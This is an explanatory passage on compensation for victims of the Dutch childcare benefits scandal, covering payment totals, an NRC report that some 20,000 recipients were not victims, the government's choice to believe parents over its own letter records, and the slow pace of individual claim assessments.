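By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation, and the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The government had spent €6.9 billion on the whole operation, including just over €1.7 billion on these main payments. The rest went on debt relief, payments to children, staff and other costs. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total.

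Some of that money may have gone to the wrong people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said at least 20,000 recipients were not victims. At the minimum payment of €30,000 each, they would have received at least €600 million. The government had counted parents as victims if the authority stopped their benefits without first sending a letter inviting them to respond. It assumed that its records of these letters were incomplete and believed parents who said they had received none. Government auditors later found the records reliable. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not give a figure without reassessing every file.

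Believing the parents was understandable after the state had wrongly called so many of them frauds, and a strict test would have left some real victims without help. Reliable records would have made the choice easier. An organisation that keeps a record of each decision, the reasons for it and the letters it sent can find most victims itself, without asking them to prove their case. It can then pay them a minimum amount immediately and assess individually only larger losses and disputed cases.

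Individual assessment is slow. In September 2026 the foundation that handles most Dutch claims for additional losses was completing about 300 a month, but needed at least 675 to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). Some parents will have waited more than a decade since the authority first stopped their benefits.
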